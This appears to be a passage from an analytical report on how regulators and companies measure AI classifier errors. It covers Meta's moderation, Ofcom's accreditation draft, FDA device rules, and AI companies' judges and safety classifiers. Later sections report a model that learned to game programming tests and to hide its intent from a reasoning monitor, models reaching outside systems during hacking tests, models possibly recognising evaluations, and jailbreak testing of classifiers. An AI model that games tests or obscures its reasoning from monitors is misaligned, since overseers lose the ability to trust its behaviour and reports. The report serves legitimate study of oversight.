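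In Meta's tests, the models reportedly made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Some insiders told the *Financial Times* that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that there were too few measures of performance. Meta rejected these criticisms. The change could save billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that this is its main motive. A company that saves money when a classifier passes still has a reason to judge it leniently if it runs the gate itself.

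According to heise, Meta also reportedly changed models during the rollout, telling employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Under the rule Zeloni and colleagues apply to chatbot judges, the new model would have to pass the gate again.

By autumn, the complaints were more specific. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Brazilian President Lula's campaign, the US protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida all ran into restrictions, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. In July, Constantin (2026) had already reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. That is hard to reconcile with the promise about account appeals, unless people make the final decision only after software has rejected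 a user's appeal.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a November *Guardian* report in which employees described "skeleton teams" and AI that struggled with nuance, especially outside English. Meta replied that its "latest tests" showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, the same figures that had appeared in June. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier rate, but it doesn't measure AI errors, because some of the takedowns may have been correct or made by people, and the group may simply have heard of more cases.

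Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Meta hasn't published enough. It says each model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but its March announcements don't include the benchmarks, the number of items tested, confidence intervals, results by language or the actual error rates. A 60% reduction could be from 50% to 20% or from 1% to 0.4%, and only the second would be good enough for automatic removal. The average improvement of 13% could also include policy areas where the models did worse than people, even though Meta had promised to switch only where they did better.

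The company does publish error figures for its platforms as a whole. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content, and mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled false positives. But nearly all content is harmless and stays up, so this percentage would be small under almost any system. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives more useful figures for the third quarter of 2025. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, with more than 52 million false positives in total. These figures predate the March announcement and don't distinguish the new AI systems from older software or human reviewers.

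The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the potential benefits. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked Meta to publish its test results, show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and accept independent oversight. If the systems are as good as Meta believes, publishing their error rates by language and policy area before and after each handover would answer much of the criticism.

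### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Operators often keep a person in the process as a safeguard, but automation bias can weaken that safeguard. In an experiment published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and even the most experienced only 46%. The difference between the two conditions somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also help.

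The Swedish trial shows that people and AI can do well together despite this. If the software is usually right, going along with it usually improves the result. But the safeguard can be weak even while average accuracy rises, and an operator that measures only the average won't notice the weakness.

A rollout can measure deference directly. The operator hides the classifier's output from reviewers on a random share of cases, and experts later establish the right answers. Among the cases the classifier got wrong:

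deference = reviewers' error rate with the output visible − their error rate with it hidden

Suppose reviewers get 85% of cases right without help. When they can see the classifier's output, they are right on 95% of the cases it got right, but on only 60% of those it got wrong. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the reviewers' overall accuracy still rises from 85% to about 93%. But they now miss 40% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with 15% if they had worked independently, so deference is 25 percentage points.

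Classifier errors may be too rare to show quickly how often reviewers catch them. The operator can then plant some wrong outputs among the real ones, provided someone corrects the resulting decisions before they affect anybody. The share of outputs that reviewers overturn is easier to collect but hard to interpret alone. If they overturn 1%, the classifier may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving outputs without checking them carefully. A falling share is more worrying if reviewers are also spending less time on each case or missing more of the planted errors.

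When reviewers defer to a classifier, its mistakes can also carry over into later versions. heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If reviewers had accepted the software's mistakes, the next model would learn them as correct answers, and a test against the same reviewers' labels wouldn't reveal them.

Operators can reduce deference to the classifier by asking reviewers to record their own decisions before they see its output, though this loses much of the time the classifier was meant to save. If reviewers still miss most of the planted errors, operators should treat the classifier as if it acted alone and hold it to the stricter limits for automatic decisions.

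## Approval by regulators

A company that runs its own readiness gate chooses the test and the pass mark, and it often saves money if the classifier passes. If a regulator must approve the classifier, at least part of that decision belongs to a body that gains less from a pass.

In an evidence review, the developer tests the classifier and the regulator assesses the results. This is fairly cheap, and the regulator can ask about things no single test covers, such as how the developer handles updates. But the developer picks the test items. If one company tests an abuse-image classifier on landscapes and another uses family beach photos, the first will probably report fewer false alarms even if the two classifiers are equally good.

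In an independent test, the regulator or its contractor runs every classifier on the same hidden dataset. This prevents developers from choosing easy items and lets buyers compare the results. But someone has to collect, label and guard the data, and the results apply only to traffic that resembles the test data.

A regulator can set a maximum error rate, such as a false positive rate of 0.1%. If developers measure the rate on their own data, those with easier test items are more likely to meet the limit. A single limit for all uses is also likely to be too strict for sending items to human review or too loose for deleting them automatically.

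### The UK's minimum standards

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can issue a Technology Notice that orders an online service to use software that detects terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must first accredit the software against minimum standards of accuracy that the government has approved. For terrorism, a notice can cover only public content, but for CSEA it can also cover private messages.

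Ofcom sent the government draft minimum standards of accuracy in May 2026, which appear in its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scores and thresholds given here come from the draft, which ministers could change before publication.

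The draft has four principles, divided into 16 objectives:

- **Technical performance** covers test results, the quality of the datasets, whether results are reproducible, and checks against expert human judgement.
- **Fairness** covers bias, data processing, and whether Ofcom and the platforms can understand the software's decisions.
- **Robustness** covers secure development, performance over time, recovery from failures, reliability on different services and devices, and resistance to attack.
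- **Maintainability** covers updates, quality assurance, data retention and customer feedback.

Developers answer several questions on each objective and submit evidence. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and nothing if it is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is:

score = 100 × points earned ÷ (5 × number of questions)

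The score for a principle uses the same formula, applied to all the questions under it. To pass, the software needs at least:

- 80 for the objective on performance metrics
- 40 for each of the other 15 objectives
- 60 for each principle
- 60 overall

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall = 0.3 × technical performance + 0.3 × fairness + 0.3 × robustness + 0.1 × maintainability

Ofcom gives five sample questions for performance metrics, covering overall results, unusual cases where errors are more common, studies over time, the effect of features such as image resolution, and the reliability of confidence scores. A developer with four full marks and one partial mark gets 21 of 25 points, or 84%, and passes this objective. A developer with three full marks and two partial ones gets 17 points, or 68%, and the software fails.

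A partial answer therefore earns few points. If a developer gave evidence with notable limitations on every question, the software would score 20 and fail every objective. It would reach the minimum of 60 for a principle with full marks on half the questions and partial marks on the rest.

The weights can never change the outcome, because software that scores at least 60 on every principle must also score at least 60 overall. Maintainability counts for only 10% of the overall score, but a score of 59 on it still results in failure.

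If the final list has five questions like the samples, four full marks and a zero would give exactly 80, which is a pass. A developer could therefore score enough to pass the objective while submitting nothing on overall results, the question that asks for the false positive rate. Ofcom describes that rate as mandatory, so an assessor would presumably refuse such a submission. The rules would be safer if they stated that a zero on this question means failure.

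Some developers never had access to their software's training data or to its inputs and outputs, so they may be unable to answer questions about bias, data processing or checks against human judgement. If Ofcom accepts their reason for not answering, it leaves those questions out of the calculation. A developer could then pass the whole fairness principle by meeting the one remaining objective, that people can understand the software's decisions. Meeting that objective doesn't establish that error rates are similar for different groups of people.

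### What earns full marks

Ofcom's sample questions are more demanding than its scoring formula might suggest. On the question about overall results, a developer earns 1 point for reporting averages and variances from a limited or unvaried dataset. Earning the full 5 points requires large and representative tests, a breakdown of false positives by type of content and language where relevant, and independent verification. Ofcom gives studies over time 1 point if they last less than six months, and it prefers studies longer than a year.

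An outsider may check the software before it passes. But the developer can choose both the outsider and the dataset, so the check is still not a common test.

Ofcom reports that some respondents to its consultation found the objectives vague. One said it was unclear how a developer should measure "consistent performance over time", and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads UK police work on serious crime, thought the wording on secure development was unclear. Ofcom replied that the questions would supply the detail, since it can revise them as technology changes without asking ministers to approve new standards. This is practical, but it means Ofcom can change much of the actual standard by rewriting the questions.

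### No required false positive rate

Developers have to report a false positive rate, but the draft doesn't set a maximum. Suppose a service scans 10 million images, 100 of which show abuse, and the software catches 90 of those:

| False positive rate | Harmless images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

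All three versions could earn full marks for a thorough evaluation. The developer must use the results to decide whether the software is suitable for its intended environment, so an assessor could mark down a claim that a 1% rate is good enough. But assessors have no numerical threshold to apply, so two of them could easily disagree.

There is a reasonable case for leaving a maximum false positive rate out of the standards. They have to cover tools that match files against a list of known images, classifiers that judge new images, and text classifiers that look for terrorist propaganda. A limit that a matching tool meets easily could exclude every text classifier. The acceptable rate also depends on how many items a service scans and whether people check the flagged items. Ofcom intends to consider the false positive rate again before it orders a particular service to use the software.

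Ofcom could deal with much of this by setting limits for each category of tool and each level of authority. Its draft application form already asks whether people must review all, some or none of the software's detections, so Ofcom will have the information it needs.

### The independent test that Ofcom left out

In its original consultation in December 2024, Ofcom raised the possibility of an independent performance test for software that had passed the evidence review. In its plans for the test, Ofcom listed ten measures, including the false positive rate, the share of illegal items missed, precision and speed, and proposed to calculate benchmark thresholds for them.

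The test data would have mixed illegal and harmless material. Ofcom wanted extra harmless items that share features with the illegal ones, such as legal pornography for abuse-image tools and religious content for some terrorism tools. It would have kept the data from developers and checked a random sample of items for quality. It also considered including more illegal material than a normal service carries. Enriching a test set this way makes misses easier to measure but inflates precision.

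Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote, estimated the cost of running the scheme:

| | Evidence review only | With independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

The study expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. Testing adds about £1 million (comparing the low estimates) to £7.5 million (comparing the high ones) in the first year, or between £12,000 and £190,000 per applicant. This would be a large expense for a small company if Ofcom passed it on, but it is modest for a check on software that a service might have to run on millions of people's private messages.

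The law is a more serious obstacle. Holding images of child abuse is a crime except in defined circumstances, so few organisations could supply the data or run the test. Those PUBLIC consulted generally preferred to keep the material on the tester's premises instead of in the cloud. Ofcom had also recognised that it might not obtain enough separate collections of images. If developers had trained their software on much of the same material, the test would overstate how well the software detects new images.

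Ofcom's final advice recommended only the evidence review, to avoid undue cost and complexity and to keep the standards no higher than necessary. Accreditation is voluntary for developers, so a demanding test might have left Ofcom with no accredited software and therefore no power to require any. This is a real risk, since potential applicants told PUBLIC that they would take part only if the commercial benefits justified the effort. The Internet Watch Foundation and the children's charity NSPCC suggested turning accreditation into a respected public certificate, which would give developers a reason to apply, but Ofcom doesn't intend accreditation to work that way.

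### What the police and companies wanted

The National Crime Agency (NCA) favoured stronger common testing. It argued that testing every product on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could help people trust the results. It wanted a stated ratio of harmless to illegal material, but asked who could lawfully supply and store the material. Videntifier, a company that makes matching tools, suggested that developers report results on named industry databases or be given a standard one to test on.

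Ofcom replied to these suggestions that, even if it told developers which dataset to use, it would have no simple way to know whether they had run the test honestly or had processed the data to make the software look more accurate. This problem is at least as bad when developers also choose the dataset, which is a good argument for having someone other than the developers run the test.

Google noted that countries and services define terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse content differently, so the same item could have different correct labels. It also suggested using measures that platforms already report under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Ofcom will accept these as evidence. Reusing them would save work, but the platforms' first harmonised accuracy figures evidently cover very different sets of content.

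X wanted continuing evaluation that included performance on X, rather than on a hypothetical service. The NCA said testers might need to assess a company's whole process, because several tools could affect the result together. Ofcom declined to do this at the accreditation stage because it won't yet know which service might have to use the software.

Cyacomb, which makes detection software, thought Ofcom might be able to accredit file matching in general instead of each product. Ofcom sensibly rejected this. As the infant kidney model showed, even a different image format can ruin a classifier, so good results from one product can't show that another using the same method works.

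Ofcom could still carry out part of the independent test without holding any abuse images. A false positive rate depends only on harmless items, so a tester could run the software on family photographs, medical pictures of children and legal pornography. If the software flagged none of about 30,000 such images, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the false positive rate on such images is below 0.01%, by the calculation in the section on audits. Software that never flagged anything would also pass, so developers' evidence or a small test run by the police would have to show how often the software misses abuse images. But false positives threaten innocent users most directly, and they are easier to test for lawfully than misses.

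### From accreditation to a Technology Notice

Accreditation only allows Ofcom to consider requiring a service to use the software. It isn't an endorsement, and it doesn't oblige any service to use it. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert, warn the service and let it respond. It must also conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, considering how common the illegal content is on the service, how much harm it does and what the service already does to find it. If Ofcom wants to require accredited software, it must also consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether less intrusive measures would achieve a significant reduction in that content.

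The civil liberties groups Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and the Open Rights Group called for accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. The Open Rights Group also wanted Ofcom to assess the harm that scanning software can cause, especially if it weakens end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. X argued that software can't scan for specific content in encrypted messages without compromising the encryption.

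Ofcom again answered that it can't assess these effects until it knows the service and the content. This is convincing for proportionality, because scanning public posts on a forum with a serious abuse problem is very different from scanning everyone's private messages, even with the same software. It is less convincing for weaknesses in the product itself. Some respondents warned, for instance, that attackers might reconstruct images from the digital fingerprints that matching tools use. An assessor could examine that risk before anyone chooses a service. The draft's objectives on secure development and resistance to attack may cover this attack, though they don't name it.

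The two-step process also means that, in principle, software could go from its developer's own tests to compulsory use without any regulator having measured its errors. Accreditation relies on the developer's evidence because Ofcom will look at the actual service later. Ofcom will then consider whether an independent compatibility test is appropriate, but it hasn't committed to running one every time. The expert's report and the service's objections might well reveal a problem, but neither is a substitute for running the software on a sample of the service's content.

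A notice can stay in force for up to 36 months. Ofcom can require the service to run a complaints procedure for people whose content it removes, and can also consider requiring human moderation. As of mid-November 2026, Ofcom had not announced any accredited software, so it was not yet clear how strictly it would assess the evidence.

### The decisions of November 2026

Ofcom can also use its codes of practice to recommend a kind of detection software without naming an accredited product. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use software that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images.

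The codes already recommended hash matching, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Ofcom extended this recommendation to more services and added hash matching for terrorism content. Hash matching can't detect new abuse images. A classifier can, but it has to assess the picture itself, including whether the person in it is a child, so mistakes are much more likely.

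The new recommendation is narrower than a Technology Notice can be. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that it covers only content users share publicly, and that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate personal devices, so it did not tell companies to scan images on people's phones before encryption. The rules also would not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. High costs or the need to redesign a product would not by themselves excuse a company.

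The criteria for choosing a classifier matter more under a code than under a notice, because a code that recommends a kind of technology leaves the service to pick the product. A service can ask a supplier for the same evidence that Ofcom's assessors would want, but an instruction to use something "accurate" or "effective" would give it little help in choosing. As the table of false positive rates shows, two products that both catch 90% of abuse images can have very different false positive rates. The most useful criteria would specify the test data, the largest acceptable false positive rate and the number of flags that people have to check.

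Ofcom has also decided that services must permanently ban adults they find sharing child abuse material or grooming children, which makes human review especially important. There are exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report an image they didn't want. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the classifier in the table would flag about 1,000 harmless images and 90 that show abuse. If each image came from a different person and the service banned them all, more than nine in ten bans would be mistakes. Trained reviewers should therefore confirm each flag before a ban, and the service should plant known harmless items among the flags to check that reviewers aren't simply approving every one.

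Ofcom postponed much of its June 2025 proposal, which included automated tools to detect grooming, fraud and illegal suicide content. According to Martin, it has dropped the requirement to detect fraud automatically because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for abuse images. It will consult in spring 2027 on detecting a broader range of harms. The delay is reasonable because a classifier for fraud or grooming has to interpret conversations and intentions, and qualified reviewers probably disagree more often about these than about abuse images.

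### Medical advice and medical devices in the United States

In American law, the first question about medical software is whether it is a device at all. Since a change that Congress made in 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
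2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads a patient's record and lists suitable blood pressure drugs, with the guideline behind each suggestion, could meet all four conditions. Software that looks for disease in a photograph of the eye fails the first, even if it explains its results well. An alert that a patient may be developing sepsis would probably fail the fourth because the decision is urgent.

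A doctor who sees only a risk score of 82 can't check how the software reached it. So that clinicians can review a recommendation, the FDA's guidance recommends telling them in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what evidence supports it. The guidance also recommends telling them when important information about the patient is missing.

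The FDA's 2022 version of the guidance generally treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that the software was a device. In the January 2026 revision, the agency says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change removes an incentive to add poor alternatives to avoid regulation. It also makes the clinician's own check more important, because the software shows no alternatives that might prompt the clinician to reconsider.

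Clinicians who can review advice don't necessarily do so, which weakens this boundary. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment often accepted wrong suggestions, and a busy doctor may likewise defer to a drug recommendation. Software on the unregulated side needs no FDA review before a hospital uses it, so the hospital's own audit and silent trial may be the only gates.

### The evidence a device needs

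If software counts as a device, the evidence regulators require depends on its risk and on whether something similar is already on the market. For most moderate-risk devices, the developer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Developers of image-reading software can often show equivalence using stored images and expert labels, without a trial on new patients. As with non-inferiority tests, standards can gradually fall if each new product is slightly worse than the last.

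If a device poses low to moderate risk and no similar product exists, the developer can ask the FDA to create a new category. The agency then decides what evidence and safeguards it will require to ensure that such devices are acceptably safe and effective, and later products can use the first as their comparison. IDx-DR came to market this way. The highest-risk devices need the fullest review, in which the developer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials.

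The FDA doesn't normally run these tests itself. It can advise on the design of a study before it starts, then examine the protocol, the reference standard and the results. This can add a lot to an evidence review. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, the company couldn't adjust the limits or the software after seeing the results. The UK draft doesn't prevent a developer from working like this, and doing so would help it earn full marks. But an applicant can also submit results from tests it designed alone and finished years ago.

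### The two systems side by side

| | UK accreditation, May 2026 draft | US review of medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer or a tester it chooses | The developer, often with outside investigators |
| Test data | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer, sometimes with FDA advice |
| Required error rate | None | No general rate, but a study can have its own limits |
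| Setting of use | Intended environment at accreditation, actual service before a notice | Intended patients, users and equipment |
| Result of approval | Ofcom may consider making a service use the software | The company may sell the device |

The FDA and Ofcom both mainly review evidence that developers produce, and neither tests every product on a common dataset. The FDA ties its decision more closely to a particular use. For example, it limited IDx-DR to one camera model. Ofcom examines a product without knowing where it will run, and handles updates and renewed accreditation separately.

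Ofcom's lighter test is harder to defend because its approval can lead to a service being required to use the software. A hospital that doubts an authorised device can decline to buy it, or first test it on its own patients without using the results in their care. A service that receives a Technology Notice can object, but it can't choose to do without the software. Ofcom should therefore routinely have the software independently tested on the service's own content before issuing a notice, and publish the resulting false positive rate.

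## Judges and safety classifiers at AI companies

Before releasing a model, AI companies use an automated judge to score its answers in safety tests, and the scores help them decide whether to release it. After the release, an automated safety classifier checks live requests and can block an answer within seconds. A classifier's mistake wrongly blocks one user's answer or lets a dangerous one through to that user, while a consistent blind spot in a judge can lead the company to release a faulty model to all its users.

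### Human checks on judges

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives figures for two judges, one of which checked factual claims. People who assessed the same claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time, but that rate doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people had. That may well be true, but anyone who settles a disagreement after reading the judge's objection may defer to it.

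The other judge looked for deception in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimated its precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%. It flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's answers and 4.8% of those from an earlier model, o3. A reader can correct such figures:

true rate = flagged share × precision ÷ sensitivity

This gives estimated true rates of 2.0% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for o3, so the judge's false positives and missed cases nearly cancel out. But precision falls as true cases get rarer, so it can't be 81% for both models unless the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate also differed between them. If OpenAI measured the 81% on o3's answers, and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate were the same for GPT-5, the true rate for GPT-5 would be about 1.4%. Readers need to know which answers people labelled, and how many, to interpret the result.

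Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that writes and grades behavioural tests, in December 2025. It reported that staff had scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, Opus 4.1's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.92, and because its score was the best of 11, luck probably inflated it. A high correlation also doesn't show that a judge draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour where people would.

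Neither set of figures has separate error rates for serious and trivial failures, which a release gate needs most. Anthropic has since published more about the monitors that watch its models at work inside the company, in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The appendix covers how Anthropic tests the monitors and what their important limitations are.

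### Joint tests by governments

In an exercise led by Singapore, government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The institutes then compared a judge's assessments of the answers with those of human annotators.

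The results, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, showed that the models' safeguards and the judge's reliability both varied between languages. Variation in the judge makes variation in the safeguards harder to measure. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in each. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, the measured rates are 10.8% and 7.8%. The model would look safer in Telugu only because the judge misses more harmful answers in that language. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for annotators, and stress tests of the judge's prompt.

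The network's next exercise covered agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to find problems in the test methods, not to rank models. An agent's final message may be harmless even if it leaked a password ten steps earlier, so a judge has to assess the whole record of its actions. That record is longer than the final message and is also harder for people to label.

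In January 2026, NIST, the US standards body, published voluntary draft guidance titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers defining an evaluation's purpose, choosing a suitable benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is about evaluations in general and doesn't set a pass mark for a judge, so a developer who follows it still has to decide how many missed failures are too many.

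### Judges from the same family

A company that tests a new model often has good reasons to use its own earlier model as the judge. The earlier model may be the strongest one available, and using it keeps confidential transcripts inside the company. But a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family, for example when one version of Claude grades another.

A higher score isn't a bias if the answers really are better, so testers need human ratings as well. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

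family bias = (judge's average for its own family − judge's average for others) − (human average for that family − human average for others)

If a judge gives its own family 4.3 and other models 3.9, while people give them 4.0 and 3.9, the judge's gap is 0.4 points and the human gap is 0.1, so the bias is 0.3 points. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used a more careful statistical version of this comparison on over 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with nine judges and expert human ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave scores that were too high to their own answers and to those of other models from the same developer.

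The bias raises the scores of both a company's new model and its previous one, so it matters less when the company compares the two than when it holds the new model to a fixed limit or compares it with a competitor's. Using a judge from another developer is an easy way to check for the bias, but two judges can miss the same errors, so some human labels are still necessary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's argument that there is a low risk from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Such a review can find errors in the argument, but a favourable verdict from Claude adds little evidence that Claude is safe.

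### Training against the judge

Developers also use judges in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the judge mistakes some bad answers for good ones, training makes those more likely too. The judge's average error rate on ordinary answers is then a poor guide to its error rate on the trained model's answers.

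*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that could see only its actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the model's reward. With enough training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent. The monitor missed most of the cheating, so a company that looked only at the monitor's flags would have concluded that the training had worked.

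A gate should use a judge that was not used in training, preferably one that differs from the training judge in more than its prompt. It also needs new human labels for the newly trained model's answers, since labels for the old model's answers can't show which judge errors the new model has learned to exploit.

Outsiders often can't tell how far this has gone. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 edition, lists "quite a lot" of exposure of models' written reasoning to grading pressure among the issues raised in the company's report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She doesn't offer a measurement, but Baker and colleagues' result makes her point plausible.

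### Events too rare to test

Companies most want to catch events that have hardly ever happened, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for such events. Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during tests of hacking skill because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet.

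An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

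Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but by the same calculation as for planted cases, the search's sensitivity could be as low as 47%. Even that figure assumes that unknown incidents would resemble the known ones, which all came from tests built by one outside partner. If Claude had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms alongside the four real incidents.

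Testers can build artificial cases instead, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Artificial cases are more useful for testing a monitor than for estimating how often a model misbehaves. Testers can write a transcript of a break-in themselves and measure whether the monitor flags it, without having to get a model to attempt one.

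### Anthropic's safety classifiers

Unlike judges, live safety classifiers process plenty of traffic, but almost none of it is dangerous. Anthropic described its first "constitutional classifiers" in a paper in January 2025. The company writes rules for permitted and forbidden content, uses a language model to generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. The classifiers' main purpose is to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

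Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of that paper, reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and did about as well on artificial attacks. It had not gone through the thousands of hours of human attacks that the prototype had, so the evidence of strength against human attackers and the evidence of a low refusal rate came from different systems.

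*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe would have sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 0.05% of all requests.

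The system refused about one in 2,000 of all requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false positive rate was at most about one in 2,000 harmless requests. Precision, the share of refusals that were correct, could still be low. If ten of every million requests were dangerous, at most 2% of the refusals could have been correct. Reviewers could measure precision by labelling a few hundred of the refused requests.

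The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the effect of the new design:

| System | Requests refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious gaps found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

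Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the new system's refusal rate was about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Anthropic gained most from the reduction in computing power, since the final system uses only about 3.5% as much as the older design.

The last column comes from paid testers who tried to defeat the systems. A gap counted as serious if it let testers get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 serious gaps in about 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in about 198,000 on the final system. If the two systems were equally strong and attempts were independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time. The final system is probably at least as strong, but one gap is too few to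 measure how much stronger it is.

An error rate also covers only the traffic a classifier reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The share of dangerous requests that a company catches is:

overall sensitivity = share of dangerous requests the classifier reads × sensitivity on those requests

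The first term was zero for the contractors' chats, however good the classifier was. Contractors may be less likely than anonymous users to misuse a model, but the gap lasted eleven months. A harmless test message inserted into each source of traffic every day would have exposed it almost immediately.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with stricter classifiers for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the system can send it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

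Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic set them to block some requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

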